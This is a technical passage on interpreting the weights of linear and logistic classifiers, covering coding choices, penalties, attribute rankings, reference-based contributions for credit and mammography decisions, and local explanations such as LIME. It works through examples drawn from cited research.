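When a model contains interactions, which are products of two attributes, the effect of changing one attribute can depend on the values at which the others are fixed. *A New Look at the Odds Ratio in Logistic Regression* (2025) defines a basic odds ratio for yes/no attributes, in which one attribute switches from 0 to 1 while all the others stay at 0. Without interactions, the ratio would be the same if the others stayed at 1. Suppose, though, that smoking has a weight of 0.5, asbestos exposure 0.8, and their product 1.0. Smoking then adds only its own weight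 of 0.5 to the log-odds of someone without asbestos exposure, but 1.5 to those of someone with it.

Sometimes the other attributes cannot stay fixed. A lesion has only one recorded shape, so correcting "oval" to "irregular" changes the total by six points, not four, and multiplies the odds by 6.2.

The scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* uses a 1985 survey of 534 US workers to fit a model that predicts the base-10 logarithm of hourly wage. The model's weights can be read like a classifier's, with the logarithm of the wage in place of the log-odds. The weight of age is surprisingly negative, at −0.031 per year, so one more year lowers the predicted wage by about 7% if education and experience stay the same.

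However, experience in this survey is almost exactly age minus years of education minus six, so nobody can get a year older while the other two stay the same. Someone who spends the year working gains a year of experience, which has a weight of 0.035, and their predicted wage rises by about 1%. Someone who spends it studying gains a year of education, which has a weight of 0.055, and their predicted wage rises by about 6%. The negative weight on age is arithmetically correct, but it does not mean that a person's predicted wage falls as they get older.

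### From odds to probabilities

The same weight changes the probability by different amounts, depending on the case's starting probability. Here is the effect of adding an irregular shape to three lesions that are neither oval nor irregular.

| Other attributes | Risk without irregular shape | Risk with it | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumscribed margin, under 60 | 10.6% | 28.6% | 18 |
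| None | 35.2% | 64.8% | 30 |
| Spiculated margin, 60 or over | 71.4% | 89% | 18 |

At a probability p, the logistic curve has a slope of p(1 − p), which peaks at ¼ when p is 50%. Dividing a weight by 4 therefore gives an upper limit on how much a one-unit increase in that attribute can change the probability. Irregular shape has a weight of 1.22, so its limit is 1.22/4, or about 30 percentage points.

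Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* that published weights are a poor explanation for the people a model affects, because the weights describe changes in odds rather than in risk. In their example, a model labels anyone with a risk of 50% or more "high-risk". Alice has a risk of 10% and Bob 25%. Both are told that an attribute has a weight of 1.61, which means that one more unit of it multiplies their odds by five. With one more unit, Alice's odds rise from 0.11 to 0.56 and her risk to 36%, so she stays low-risk. Bob's odds rise from 0.33 to 1.67 and his risk to 62.5%, so he becomes high-risk. Neither could work this out from the weight without converting their risk to odds and back.

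Their remedy is to replace the S-shaped curve with three straight lines:

probability = ½ + score/5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

Among approximations to the logistic curve made of three straight pieces, the one with the constant 5.2 has the smallest squared error. Dividing a weight by 5.2 gives a change in probability, which is 0.31 for both Alice and Bob. Dervovic and colleagues add this to the original risks and get 41% and 56%. Using the formula to calculate the original risks as well gives slightly different figures, with Alice going from 8% to 39% and Bob from 29% to 60%. Either way, the decisions are the same as before, because a score of zero still corresponds to 50%.

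On public credit and bankruptcy data, the change typically lowered the AUC by no more than 0.003, and participants in a user study judged the size of changes far better with the linearised weights. But the formula turns every risk below about 7% into 0% and every risk above about 93% into 100%. For two more elaborate models of loans from Lending Club, about 80% of the outputs were exactly 0 or 1. On the breast-lesion score, a woman of 45 with an oval, circumscribed lesion would have a risk of 0% instead of 6.0%.

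The argument is strongest against a bare list of weights. A risk score comes with a table that converts totals to risks, so Alice and Bob could each look up their old and new totals without any algebra. No table can give a single change in probability that holds for everyone, because a logistic model does not have one. Dervovic and colleagues mention average marginal effects, which average the slope over a group of cases. For a linear score, this multiplies every weight by the same factor, the group's average of p(1 − p). The resulting numbers are in probability units and keep the same order as the weights, but they would change in a group with different risks.

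### Same predictions, different numbers

Several choices made before fitting can change the weights, and even their signs, while every prediction stays the same.

A weight's sign depends on which class the model treats as the class of interest, so swapping the two classes reverses every sign. The sign also depends on how the attribute is worded. In the wage model, the largest weight is −0.117, for "not a union member". The same model could be written with a weight of +0.117 for "union member" and an intercept that is 0.117 lower. A reader who notices only "union" beside a minus sign will wrongly conclude that union membership counts against the class of interest.

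The size of a weight depends on the attribute's unit, so a weight of 0.05 per year of age is the same as 0.5 per decade. Standardising an attribute makes its standard deviation the unit, so the new weight is the old one times the standard deviation, and the intercept becomes the score of an average case. This suits measurements such as blood pressure but is awkward for yes/no attributes, which cannot change by one standard deviation. If 1% of patients have a symptom, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a standardised weight of 0.3 means that having the symptom adds about 3 to a patient's log-odds.

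A categorical attribute, such as the shape of a lesion, usually becomes several yes/no attributes, with one category left out as the reference. Each weight then compares its category with the reference. The mammography records have four shapes, and the published score gives no points for round or lobular ones. Choosing another reference produces different points but identical risks:

| Reference | Oval | Round | Lobular | Irregular | Intercept | Shape attributes used | Sum of absolute points |
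|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round or lobular | −2 | 0 | 0 | +4 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Oval | – | +2 | +2 | +6 | −4 | 3 | 10 |
| Irregular | −6 | −4 | −4 | – | +2 | 3 | 14 |

In the last version, "irregular shape" is no longer on the list of attributes, although the model treats irregular lesions exactly as before. A statement such as "the model uses irregular shape but not round shape" therefore partly describes the coding. The differences between categories do not depend on the reference category, so irregular is six points above oval in every row.

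For attributes with more than two categories, the wage model includes every category, with none left out as a reference. Its six occupation weights add up to roughly zero, so each is relative to their average. Management has a weight of +0.091 and service work −0.091. If service work were the reference, all the other occupations would have positive weights, but the gap between management and service work would still be 0.18, which means a wage about 52% higher for management.

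Thresholds on the same measurement can overlap. The alternative breast-lesion score gives one point for age 45 or over and three for age 60 or over. A woman of 70 meets both conditions and gets four points, but a reader who takes them for separate age bands will give her only three. The "+3" is the difference between her score and that of an otherwise identical woman aged 45 to 59, whereas on the first card it is the difference from anyone under 60. Written as separate age bands, the score would show +1 for 45 to 59 and +4 for 60 or over, and the risks would be the same.

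### How a penalty makes coding matter

Two codings that give the same predictions can have different penalties, because the penalty depends on the weights. The L1 penalty for shape is 6 units under the published coding and 14 when irregular is the reference. If the penalty counts attributes instead, it is 2 and 3. An algorithm that starts from the coding with the larger penalty may choose a different model with different risks. Liu and colleagues' default limit of five points would also rule out the +6 and −6 in the table.

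When every category has its own attribute and there is no reference category, the penalty determines the baseline. An L1 penalty is smallest when the baseline is the median of the category values, and a count penalty is smallest when it is the most common value. Here both are zero, the value for round and lobular lesions. In the example above, overlapping age thresholds have a lower penalty than bands (1 + 3 against 1 + 4), because thresholds are penalised for each jump in risk from one age group to the next, whereas bands are penalised for each group's distance from the youngest.

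Units matter for the same reason, as with proline in the wine data. Standardising solves this for measurements, but for yes/no attributes the analyst has to decide whether to do it. Suppose λ is 0.02 and 1% of patients have a symptom. An attribute can enter the model only if its gⱼ exceeds λ. The symptom's gⱼ is the sum of the model's errors on patients who have it, divided by the total number of patients. It therefore cannot exceed 0.01, and the symptom can never enter, even if everyone who has it is ill. Standardising multiplies this gⱼ by about ten and raises its limit to 0.1, so rare yes/no attributes have a better chance of entering when they are standardised.

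A penalty can also change the sign of a weight. In the wage data, adding the same amount to the weights of experience and education and subtracting it from the weight of age leaves the predictions almost unchanged. When scikit-learn refitted its nearly unpenalised model on different parts of the data, the weight of age was sometimes negative and sometimes positive, and the weight of experience had the opposite sign. A ridge penalty, with its strength chosen by cross-validation, made both weights small and positive. The fit was about as good as before, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one sign to the other.

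### Ranking the attributes

Comparing absolute weights, the usual way to decide which attribute matters most, is reasonable for finding which yes/no attribute would change the result for a single case most. The comparison means little for attributes in different units. In the wage model, union membership has the largest absolute weight largely because its unit is the whole difference between members and non-members, while the unit of age is a single year.

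The standard correction is to multiply each weight by its attribute's standard deviation. In the wage model, this gives 0.43 for experience, 0.36 for age and 0.14 for education, while union membership falls to 0.05. The values for experience and age are large because the two attributes rise together and their contributions mostly cancel. Experience is almost exactly age minus years of education minus a constant, so we can rewrite the model without it and keep almost the same predictions. Age then has a weight of 0.004 and education 0.020, and their corrected values are both about 0.05, the same as for union membership. This doesn't support the tutorial's conclusion that age, experience and education influence the model most.

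Neither method considers how many cases an attribute appears in. Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, studied this problem on advertising data for a luxury shop. The data had several million attributes, each recording whether a person had visited a particular web address. "Sparse" in the title describes the data, since each person visits few sites, but the models may have millions of non-zero weights. Text data has the same structure, with words in place of sites.

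A simple way to include frequency is to multiply the absolute weight by the share of cases in which the attribute is present. Moeyersoms and colleagues used two more elaborate methods. For each person the model classified as a likely customer, the first looks for a smallest set of visited sites without which the classification would change. It credits the sites in that set, then adds up each site's credits over all people. The second uses Shapley values. The two methods ranked the top 1,000 sites almost identically (correlation 0.97), but their correlations with the ranking by weight were between 0.60 and 0.75.

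The site ebay.com ranked only 17th by weight, with 0.17% of the total, but it came first under the method based on smallest sets, with 7% of the total credit. To compare the rankings, the researchers kept only the top-ranked sites, set all others to zero, and counted how many people the model still classified as likely customers. For almost any number of sites, ranking by weight accounted for about half as many people as the new methods. This test measures coverage, so it favours methods that count how often a site occurs. It suits an advertiser who wants a short list that explains most of the audience, but someone looking for rare, decisive evidence would still want the weights.

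Reliance measures importance by the damage to the predictions. Liu and Lodi subtract an attribute's contribution from every score, leave the other weights as they are, and measure the increase in the average logistic loss:

Rⱼ = average of ln(1 + e^(−tᵢ(sᵢ − wⱼxᵢⱼ))) − average of ln(1 + e^(−tᵢsᵢ))

Here sᵢ is the score of case i, and tᵢ is +1 if the case belongs to the class of interest and −1 if it does not. The second average is the loss of the unchanged model. Unlike the other measures, reliance uses the actual outcomes. On new cases, an attribute with a large weight can therefore have negative reliance if it makes the predictions worse.

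Subtracting the contribution is the same as setting the attribute to zero, so the result depends on what zero represents. If age is in years, every patient becomes a newborn, and the loss rises sharply, mainly because all the scores shift by a similar amount. Subtracting the mean from each attribute beforehand, and adjusting the intercept to match, makes zero represent the average value instead. Another solution is to shuffle the attribute's values among the cases, which keeps each value realistic but can pair it with unrealistic values of other attributes.

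A constructed example shows how much the rankings can differ. Suppose a lung clinic uses a score with three yes/no attributes and an intercept of −2. The attributes are independent, and the score's probabilities are correct.

| | Coughing up blood | Smoker | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 1% | 50% | 95% |
| Weight | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Weight × standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
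| Weight × share of patients | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Reliance, compared with absence | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Reliance, compared with the average | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.004 |

Coughing up blood has the largest weight, smoking ranks first by standard deviation, and being over 40 ranks first by frequency. Ranking the attributes by how much the classifier relies on them gives the same order as frequency if each attribute is compared with its absence, and the same order as standard deviation if it is compared with its average value.

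The first-place ranking of "over 40" also depends on how the attribute is worded. If the clinic records "40 or under" instead, the weight becomes −1.0 and applies to 5% of patients. Weight times frequency drops from 0.95 to 0.05, and reliance compared with absence drops from 0.097 to 0.005, although no patient's risk has changed. The absolute weight, its product with the standard deviation, and reliance compared with the average all stay the same. These three measures are safer for a general ranking, while weighting by frequency is more useful where absence is the normal state, as with words and web pages. For a patient who has just coughed up blood, the relevant measure is that attribute's weight of 3.0.

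### Two printed lists

A list of weights should therefore state its units and how the weights are ranked. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026), for example, describes a model that predicts the finishing order of horses in Hong Kong races. It started from 2,879 attributes, including recent form, jockey and pairwise interactions, and an L1 penalty kept 103 in the version tested for accuracy. A chart shows the 20 largest absolute weights, coloured by sign, and leaves out most of the model's attributes. The continuous attributes are in standard deviations, but the paper does not mention standardising the categorical ones. If those kept their 0/1 coding, the chart compares the weight for a typical variation in a continuous attribute with the weight for the complete presence of a category.

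*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) has a fuller legend. The paper describes a program that fits readable models to DNA and RNA sequences. In one application, the models predict whether the protein PTBP1 makes cells skip or include a segment of a gene. The sparse linear model has ten attributes, such as the number of certain short patterns just before the segment. A bar shows each attribute's weight in log-odds per standard deviation. The bars run from the largest to the smallest, and their colour shows which outcome the attribute favours, so readers don't have to remember which one counts as positive. According to the legend, a change of about +0.7 in the score doubles the odds and +1.4 quadruples them. The two smallest weights round to −0.0 at one decimal place, so these attributes are in the model but barely affect a typical sequence's score.

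Saveliev and colleagues also use the ranking to choose which attributes to keep. Their program repeatedly removes the attributes with the smallest absolute standardised weights and refits the model until ten remain. It removes a quarter of the attributes at a time while there are more than 30, then one at a time. An attribute that is decisive in a few sequences could be removed early because its standardised weight may be small. In the clinic example, coughing up blood has only half the standardised weight of smoking. The program can also fit decision trees and other models, and it records each attribute's importance in those too. The researchers warn that these numbers are in different units, so only their rank order is comparable between types of model.

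The program marks any attribute whose weight has the opposite sign from the attribute's own relation to the outcome. In the first wage model, it would mark age, which has a negative weight although older workers in the survey tend to earn more. A marked weight is not necessarily wrong, but its sign holds only with the other attributes fixed.

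## Explaining one decision from the weights

A classifier's weights are the same for every case, but someone affected by a decision usually wants an explanation of their own case. On the mammography score, a 65-year-old whose lesion has an irregular shape and a circumscribed margin has 2 points and a risk of 50.0%. How much of that is due to her age depends on whom we compare her with.

### Contributions and reference cases

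The contribution of attribute j to the score of one case is

cⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − rⱼ)

where xⱼ is the attribute's value in this case and rⱼ is its value in a reference case. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, use this formula to explain why a bank refused a loan, with an application that the bank would accept as the reference. The intercept cancels, so the contributions add up to the difference between the two scores:

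c₁ + c₂ + … + cₚ = score of the case − score of the reference

The simplest reference for the 65-year-old is a patient with none of the five attributes, who has 0 points and a risk of 35.2%. Relative to that patient, the 65-year-old's contributions are the printed points: +4 for shape, −5 for margin and +3 for age. Without the age points, her score would be −1 and her risk 28.6%, so being 60 or over raises her risk by 21.4 percentage points.

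The same calculation for the other attributes shows why contributions should be reported in points or log-odds. Without the irregular shape, her risk would be 22.8%, so the shape adds 27.2 percentage points. Without the circumscribed margin, she would have 7 points and a risk of about 82.1%, so the margin lowers her risk by 32.1 percentage points. The three effects add up to 16.5 percentage points, but her risk is 14.8 percentage points above the reference patient's, because each effect depends on the starting risk.

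Another reference patient changes the explanation, although the score stays at 2 points:

| Contribution to the 65-year-old's score | Reference: none of the five attributes (0 points) | Reference: under 60, oval, circumscribed (−7 points) | Reference: 60 or over, irregular, spiculated (9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Irregular shape | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Circumscribed margin | −5 | 0 | −5 |
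| Spiculated margin | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Age 60 or over | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Total | +2 | +9 | −7 |

When she is compared with the low-risk patient in the middle column, her margin contributes nothing because both have the same one, and the main difference is shape, at six points. When she is compared with the high-risk patient in the last column, only the margin matters. All three columns are correct answers to different questions.

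The reference can also be an average. If 40% of patients were 60 or over, the average value of that attribute would be 0.4. Age would then contribute 3 × (1 − 0.4) = +1.8 points to the 65-year-old's score and 3 × (0 − 0.4) = −1.2 points to the score of a patient under 60. An attribute can therefore contribute to a patient's score even if she does not have it.

Comparing two actual patients avoids some of the coding problems that affect weights. The contributions of shape and age stay the same whichever shape is the reference category and whatever the unit of age, as long as the report adds up all the shape attributes.

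Contributions are also the Shapley values of a linear score. An attribute's Shapley value is the change in the score when that attribute switches from its reference value to the patient's value, averaged over every order in which the attributes can be switched one at a time. In a linear score, the change is the same in every order, so the average is wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ). If the reference is a group of patients, rⱼ is the group's mean.

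This result treats the attributes as independent, because switching one leaves the others unchanged. Another version of Shapley values fills in the missing attributes with values that are likely given the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two versions generally agree only when the attributes are independent.

With interactions, the order matters even for a single reference case. In the earlier model, smoking has a weight of 0.5, asbestos exposure 0.8 and their product 1.0, so someone with both scores 2.3 higher than someone with neither. Nair and colleagues derive a formula that splits the interaction equally, so smoking contributes 1.0 and asbestos 1.3. If the reference is instead a non-smoker with asbestos exposure, smoking contributes 1.5 and asbestos nothing.

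### From lost points to ranked reasons

US law entitles applicants who are turned down for credit to know the reasons, and lenders use contributions to choose which reasons to give. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how a conventional scorecard produces its points. The lender divides each attribute into categories and gives each category a weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its share among defaulters to its share among non-defaulters. The lender then fits a logistic regression to these values and multiplies each one by its attribute's fitted weight.

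Suppose 30% of defaulters but only 10% of non-defaulters use most of their credit limit. The weight of evidence for this category is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the fitted weight is 0.8, the category adds 0.88 to the log-odds of default. Lenders usually reverse the sign and rescale, so that more points mean a lower risk. If 20 points halve the odds of default, being in this category lowers an applicant's score by about 25 points.

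To rank the reasons, the lender calculates how many points the applicant lost on each attribute compared with a reference. In this invented case, the order depends on whether the reference is the best possible value or the average:

| Attribute | Best possible | Average | Applicant | Lost against best | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 15 | 45 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 38 | 10 | 30 | 28 |

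If the lender compares this applicant with the best possible values, the main reason is A. But the average applicant also loses 35 points on A, so the lender would give this reason to many people, and many successful applicants would have the same shortcoming. If the lender compares the applicant with the average, the main reason is B, on which most applicants do well and this one does not. Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly use values at or near the maximum, and suggest that a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable.

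Using an average over all applicants has a drawback too, because if the average applicant would also fail, falling short of the average does not explain the refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov report that the official guidance on the US rules describes comparisons both with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the passing score. I would prefer the narrower group for explaining a refusal, because its members got credit and the contributions add up to the applicant's distance from them.

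Even among applicants who just passed, the choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a rejection. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and fitted a model that adds up many small decision trees. One rejected applicant had recent, badly overdue payments and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the overdue payments contributed most to the gap in scores. They then compared the applicant with passing applicants whose records the model treated as more similar. This group had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their revolving credit on average, and revolving credit use became the main reason.

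The same thing would happen with a linear scorecard. Choosing references that resemble the applicant on one attribute makes that attribute's contribution smaller and moves others up the list. A lender that chose the reference separately for each applicant could therefore influence which reason comes first. A rule for choosing references, fixed in advance, would prevent this.

Grouping can also change the ranking. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and the percentage used as one attribute, because changing only one of the three would produce an impossible record. In a linear score, a group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, so three small losses can become the main reason for the decision when the lender combines them. The applicant still needs to know which of the three was the problem.

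Lost points also do not measure how much an attribute reveals about this applicant's risk, because a scorecard can deduct points twice for the same missed payment if two attributes record it.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

An applicant may care more about what would have changed the outcome than about the ranking. A flip set is a smallest set of attributes that, if changed, would reverse the classifier's decision. Liu and colleagues note that such changes are often trivial to find for a risk score, even without a calculator.

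For a linear score with a threshold, the procedure is short:

1. Calculate how far the score is from the other side of the threshold.
2. For each attribute, find the largest change in the score that its possible values allow in the needed direction.
3. Starting with the largest, add up these changes until they cover the distance.

No smaller set can work, because the k largest changes have the highest total of any k changes. This holds only if the attributes can change independently and the score has no interactions between them.

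Suppose the applicant in the invented case is 40 points short of approval. Raising A to its best value would add 45 points, enough for approval, but raising B to its best value would add only 30. So although B is the main reason for the rejection when the reference is the average, raising B alone would not change the decision. If the applicant were 25 points short, either change would be enough, and if the shortfall were 60, the applicant would need both.

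On the mammography score, the 62-year-old with an irregular, spiculated lesion has 9 points, above the 4 needed for a malignant classification at a threshold of 60%. If the shape were oval, the total would be 3, and if the margin were circumscribed, it would be 2. Either change would flip the decision. If the patient were under 60, the total would be 6 and the decision would stay the same. A radiologist double-checking this case should therefore look again at the shape and the margin.

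A flip set shows what would have to change, while a sufficient reason is a set of attributes that guarantees the decision whatever values the others take. For the 62-year-old, the irregular shape and the spiculated margin together are a sufficient reason, because they give 6 points at any age. Neither is sufficient alone. For example, an irregular lesion with a circumscribed margin would score −1 points in a patient under 60.

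With measurements, it also matters how far each value has to move. Suppose two standardised attributes have weights of 3 and 4, and the score has to rise by 10. Raising the second attribute alone would take 10/4 = 2.5 standard deviations. The nearest point on the decision boundary, measured in a straight line, is 2 standard deviations away, but reaching it means raising the first attribute by 1.2 and the second by 1.6. In general, moving to the nearest point changes every attribute in the support in proportion to its weight, and changing fewer attributes requires larger changes to those attributes.

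Nair and colleagues consider using this nearest point as the reference for explaining a refusal. It is the most favourable choice for the applicant because it requires the smallest change. However, the boundary is fitted to data, so an applicant who barely crosses it might fail again if the bank refits the model. The reference would also differ between applicants, which makes the explanations harder for a bank to justify to its customers. People can change some attributes more easily than others, so the search can be limited to the easier ones. A flip set that requires a patient to be younger can show how the score works, but the patient cannot act on it.

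### Linear explanations of opaque models

A model that is not linear has no single list of weights from which to calculate contributions. One response is to fit a sparse linear model to its behaviour around the case in question. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It works in four steps:

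1. Generate many variations of the case by changing some of its attributes.
2. Ask the opaque model for its output on each variation.
3. Give variations closer to the original case more influence on the fit.
4. Select a few attributes, often with the lasso, and fit a linear model to the outputs.

In symbols, if f is the opaque model and z a variation of the case, LIME looks for weights w that minimise

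average of closeness(z) × (f(z) − w·z)² + a penalty for complexity

where w·z is the linear score of z. Nothing in this formula forces the linear model to match f at the original case x. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measured the mismatch on neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, with ten cases from each. LIME's explanation missed the network's output in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, it was off by more than half the distance between the two classes.

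Koriche and colleagues propose probabilistic linear explanations instead. They first turn the inputs into yes/no attributes coded +1 and −1. The opaque model's output is −1 or +1 if it is a classifier, and otherwise a number between the two. An explanation of f(x) is a list of weights that meets two conditions:

- It is sparse, with at most k non-zero weights, including the intercept.
- It is anchored, so that w·x equals f(x) exactly.

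They judge an explanation by its relevance error:

average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over random cases z with w·z = w·x

Someone who sees only the explanation cannot distinguish x from any case z with w·z = w·x. For a classifier, the relevance error is therefore the probability that such a case gets a different class from x. If an explanation of a loan approval has a relevance error of 0.02, the model refuses 2% of the applicants whose w·z equals the approved applicant's w·x.

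The random cases come from a neighbourhood of x, in which each attribute independently flips with probability e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)), where the user chooses σ. At σ = 0 each attribute flips half the time, so the neighbourhood covers all possible cases evenly. At σ = 1 about 27% of the attributes flip, and at σ = 1.75 about 15%.

Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is extremely hard. Koriche and colleagues prove that for neural networks the problem is NP^PP-hard, which combines two difficulties. An algorithm has to search through the possible sets of attributes, and even to evaluate one candidate it has to count outcomes over a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. They therefore minimise an error that is easier to estimate, the fidelity error:

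average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over all random cases z

For every sparse, anchored explanation, they prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

The proof uses the cases that look the same as x. Anchoring makes w·z equal to f(x) for these cases, so the relevance error is the fidelity error averaged over them. They include every case that agrees with x on the k chosen attributes, and a case does so with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. An average over part of the neighbourhood is at most the overall average divided by that part's probability.

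With five weights, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The main experiments used five weights and σ = 1, so the guarantee was weak. On the classification datasets, the fidelity errors were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5 to 1 on the relevance error. The measured relevance errors were much lower, from 0.007 on credit approvals to 0.225 on Nomao, a dataset of business listings.

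LIME's relevance error was higher than the new method's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. It was typically about 1.3 times as high, and on the credit approvals it was 0.043 against the new method's 0.007. LIME often had the lower fidelity error, because it did not have to match the model's output at x. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which was designed around relevance error. But even the better method's error of 0.225 is high, since it means that more than a fifth of the cases that look the same as the original get the opposite class.

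The researchers use two algorithms. An exact solver finds the best explanation for a sample of 5,000 variations. Within two minutes, it proved its answers optimal on every dataset with up to 69 yes/no attributes, but in only 2 of 60 cases on datasets with 149 or more. The second algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly improves the weights and then moves them to the nearest list that is sparse and anchored. Its errors were almost the same as the solver's, and its average time never exceeded about 0.14 seconds, though it ran on a graphics processor.

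### What fitted weights describe

The weights of a sparse classifier determine its output for every case, whereas the weights of a fitted explanation summarise how an opaque model behaves around one case. The explanation's weights can change with the case, the size of the neighbourhood and the number of attributes allowed. If only five attributes are allowed, one that the opaque model uses can have a weight of zero because five others fitted better.

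The opposite can also happen. Suppose a model outputs +1 for applicants with both a high income and low debts, −1 for everyone else, and ignores home ownership. Consider an applicant for whom all three are true, with σ = 0 and up to four weights. The anchored explanation with the lowest fidelity error is

| | Intercept | High income | Low debts | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without anchoring | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
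| With anchoring | −0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

Without anchoring, the weights add up to 0.5, although the model's output is 1. Anchoring has to add the missing 0.5, and spreading it over all four weights increases the fidelity error least. The explanation has a relevance error of zero, yet it gives weight to an attribute that the model does not use. With a limit of three weights, the explanation would omit home ownership.

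Fitted contributions are also easy to misread because of how they code the attributes. Koriche and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented borrower whose interest rate is 8%. A low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history +11. In the ±1 coding, zero lies halfway between yes and no, so a long history would change the contribution from +11 to −11. The predicted rate would fall by 22 points, not 11, to −14%. The example shows why a contribution needs a stated reference even when the contributions add up to the right output.

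Nair and colleagues raise another problem with using LIME to explain refused loans. A refused application and an accepted one may be far apart, and a linear model that fits well around the refused application can be wrong about the accepted one. Sarpong and Commey add that changing attributes independently can produce cases unlike any real one. Researchers have exploited this by training models that discriminate on real data but do not discriminate on the artificial cases that LIME generates, so LIME's explanations hide the discrimination.

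### What to report with contributions

Sarpong and Commey surveyed methods that divide a prediction among its attributes and concluded that all of them rely on assumptions. One study they cite compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. Many such disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey do not consider dependence on the reference a fault unless the researcher does not state the reference or presents the result as the only correct one.

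They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report such contributions. It is designed for opaque models, so a study of a sparse classifier can satisfy much of it in a few words.

| What to report | Mammography score | Linear explanation fitted around one case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and output | Published score, in points | Opaque model, and whether the output is a class or a probability |
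| Attributes, grouping and display | Whether shape is one attribute or several | How the inputs became yes/no attributes |
| Reference | A named patient or a group average | The value from which contributions are measured |
| Meaning of a missing attribute | It takes the reference value | How the method generates variations, and how close they stay |
| Order or sampling design | Irrelevant, since every order gives the same result | How the method samples cases and selects attributes |
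| Mathematical properties | Contributions add up to the difference in score | Whether the explanation matches the output at the case |
| Approximation | None | Number of variations, random seed and spread between runs |
| Sanity check | Contributions change directly with the weights | Whether the explanation changes after scrambling the model's parameters or training labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | Exact for this score | Error on new variations, and changes between similar cases |
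| Known ways to fail | Reading a contribution as a cause of the disease | The same, plus unrealistic variations and manipulation |

For the 65-year-old, most of this fits into two sentences: "Your score is 9 points higher than that of a patient under 60 with an oval lesion and the same margin. The irregular shape accounts for 6 of those points and your age for 3."

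## Checking whether a weighted attribute is itself related to the outcome

A suppressor, which gets a weight only because it cancels noise in another attribute, can have the largest weight in a classifier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) uses an example with two attributes to warn brain researchers about this, since they often read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task. Reading a list of weights as a list of risk factors is the same mistake.

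### An unrelated attribute with the largest weight

Suppose half of all cases belong to the class of interest and half do not. Let z be +1 for the first half and −1 for the second. The two attributes are

x₁ = z + n₁

x₂ = n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are bell-shaped noise with an average of zero. The second attribute has the same distribution in both classes, so nobody could use it alone to classify a case. But the two noises are correlated. The second attribute could be a sensor that picks up the same electrical interference as the first but none of the signal.

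Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best classifier for this example. In their plots, n₁ has a variance of 0.8 and n₂ a variance of 0.5, which makes the standard deviations 0.894 and 0.707. With a correlation of 0.8 between the noises, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Predict the noise in x₁ from x₂. The best prediction is 0.8 × (0.894/0.707) × x₂, or 1.012x₂.
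2. Subtract the prediction from x₁. The result, x₁ − 1.012x₂, equals z plus leftover noise with a variance of (1 − 0.8²) × 0.8 = 0.288.
3. Assign the case to the class of interest if the result is positive.

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions. If we scale them so that their squares add up to 1, they become 0.70 and −0.71. The attribute that is independent of the class has the weight that is slightly larger in absolute value, −0.71.

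The classifier is right with probability Φ(1/s), where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the score and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| x₂ only | 50% |
| x₁ only | 86.8% |
| Both attributes | 96.9% |
| Both, after shuffling x₂ among the cases | 80.9% |

The attribute x₂ is a suppressor, so it is uninformative on its own but informative once x₁ is known. Among cases with the same x₁, those with a higher x₂ are less likely to belong to the class of interest. The classifier also relies heavily on x₂ (last row), so measuring reliance does not reveal that an attribute is a suppressor.

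An L1 penalty will not necessarily remove x₂. In a model with only an intercept, x₂ is unrelated to the errors, so it cannot be the first attribute to enter. Once x₁ has a positive weight, the model's probabilities tend to be too high for cases in which the shared noise is high. The errors are then related to x₂, and x₂ enters if this relation exceeds λ. A penalty strong enough to keep x₂ out would lower accuracy by about ten percentage points.

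A limit on the number of attributes can even favour the suppressor over a good predictor. Suppose a third attribute has its own independent noise and classifies 90% of cases correctly by itself. Together with x₁ it classifies just under 96% correctly, so the best pair is still x₁ and x₂, even though the third attribute is the best single predictor and x₂ alone cannot predict the outcome at all.

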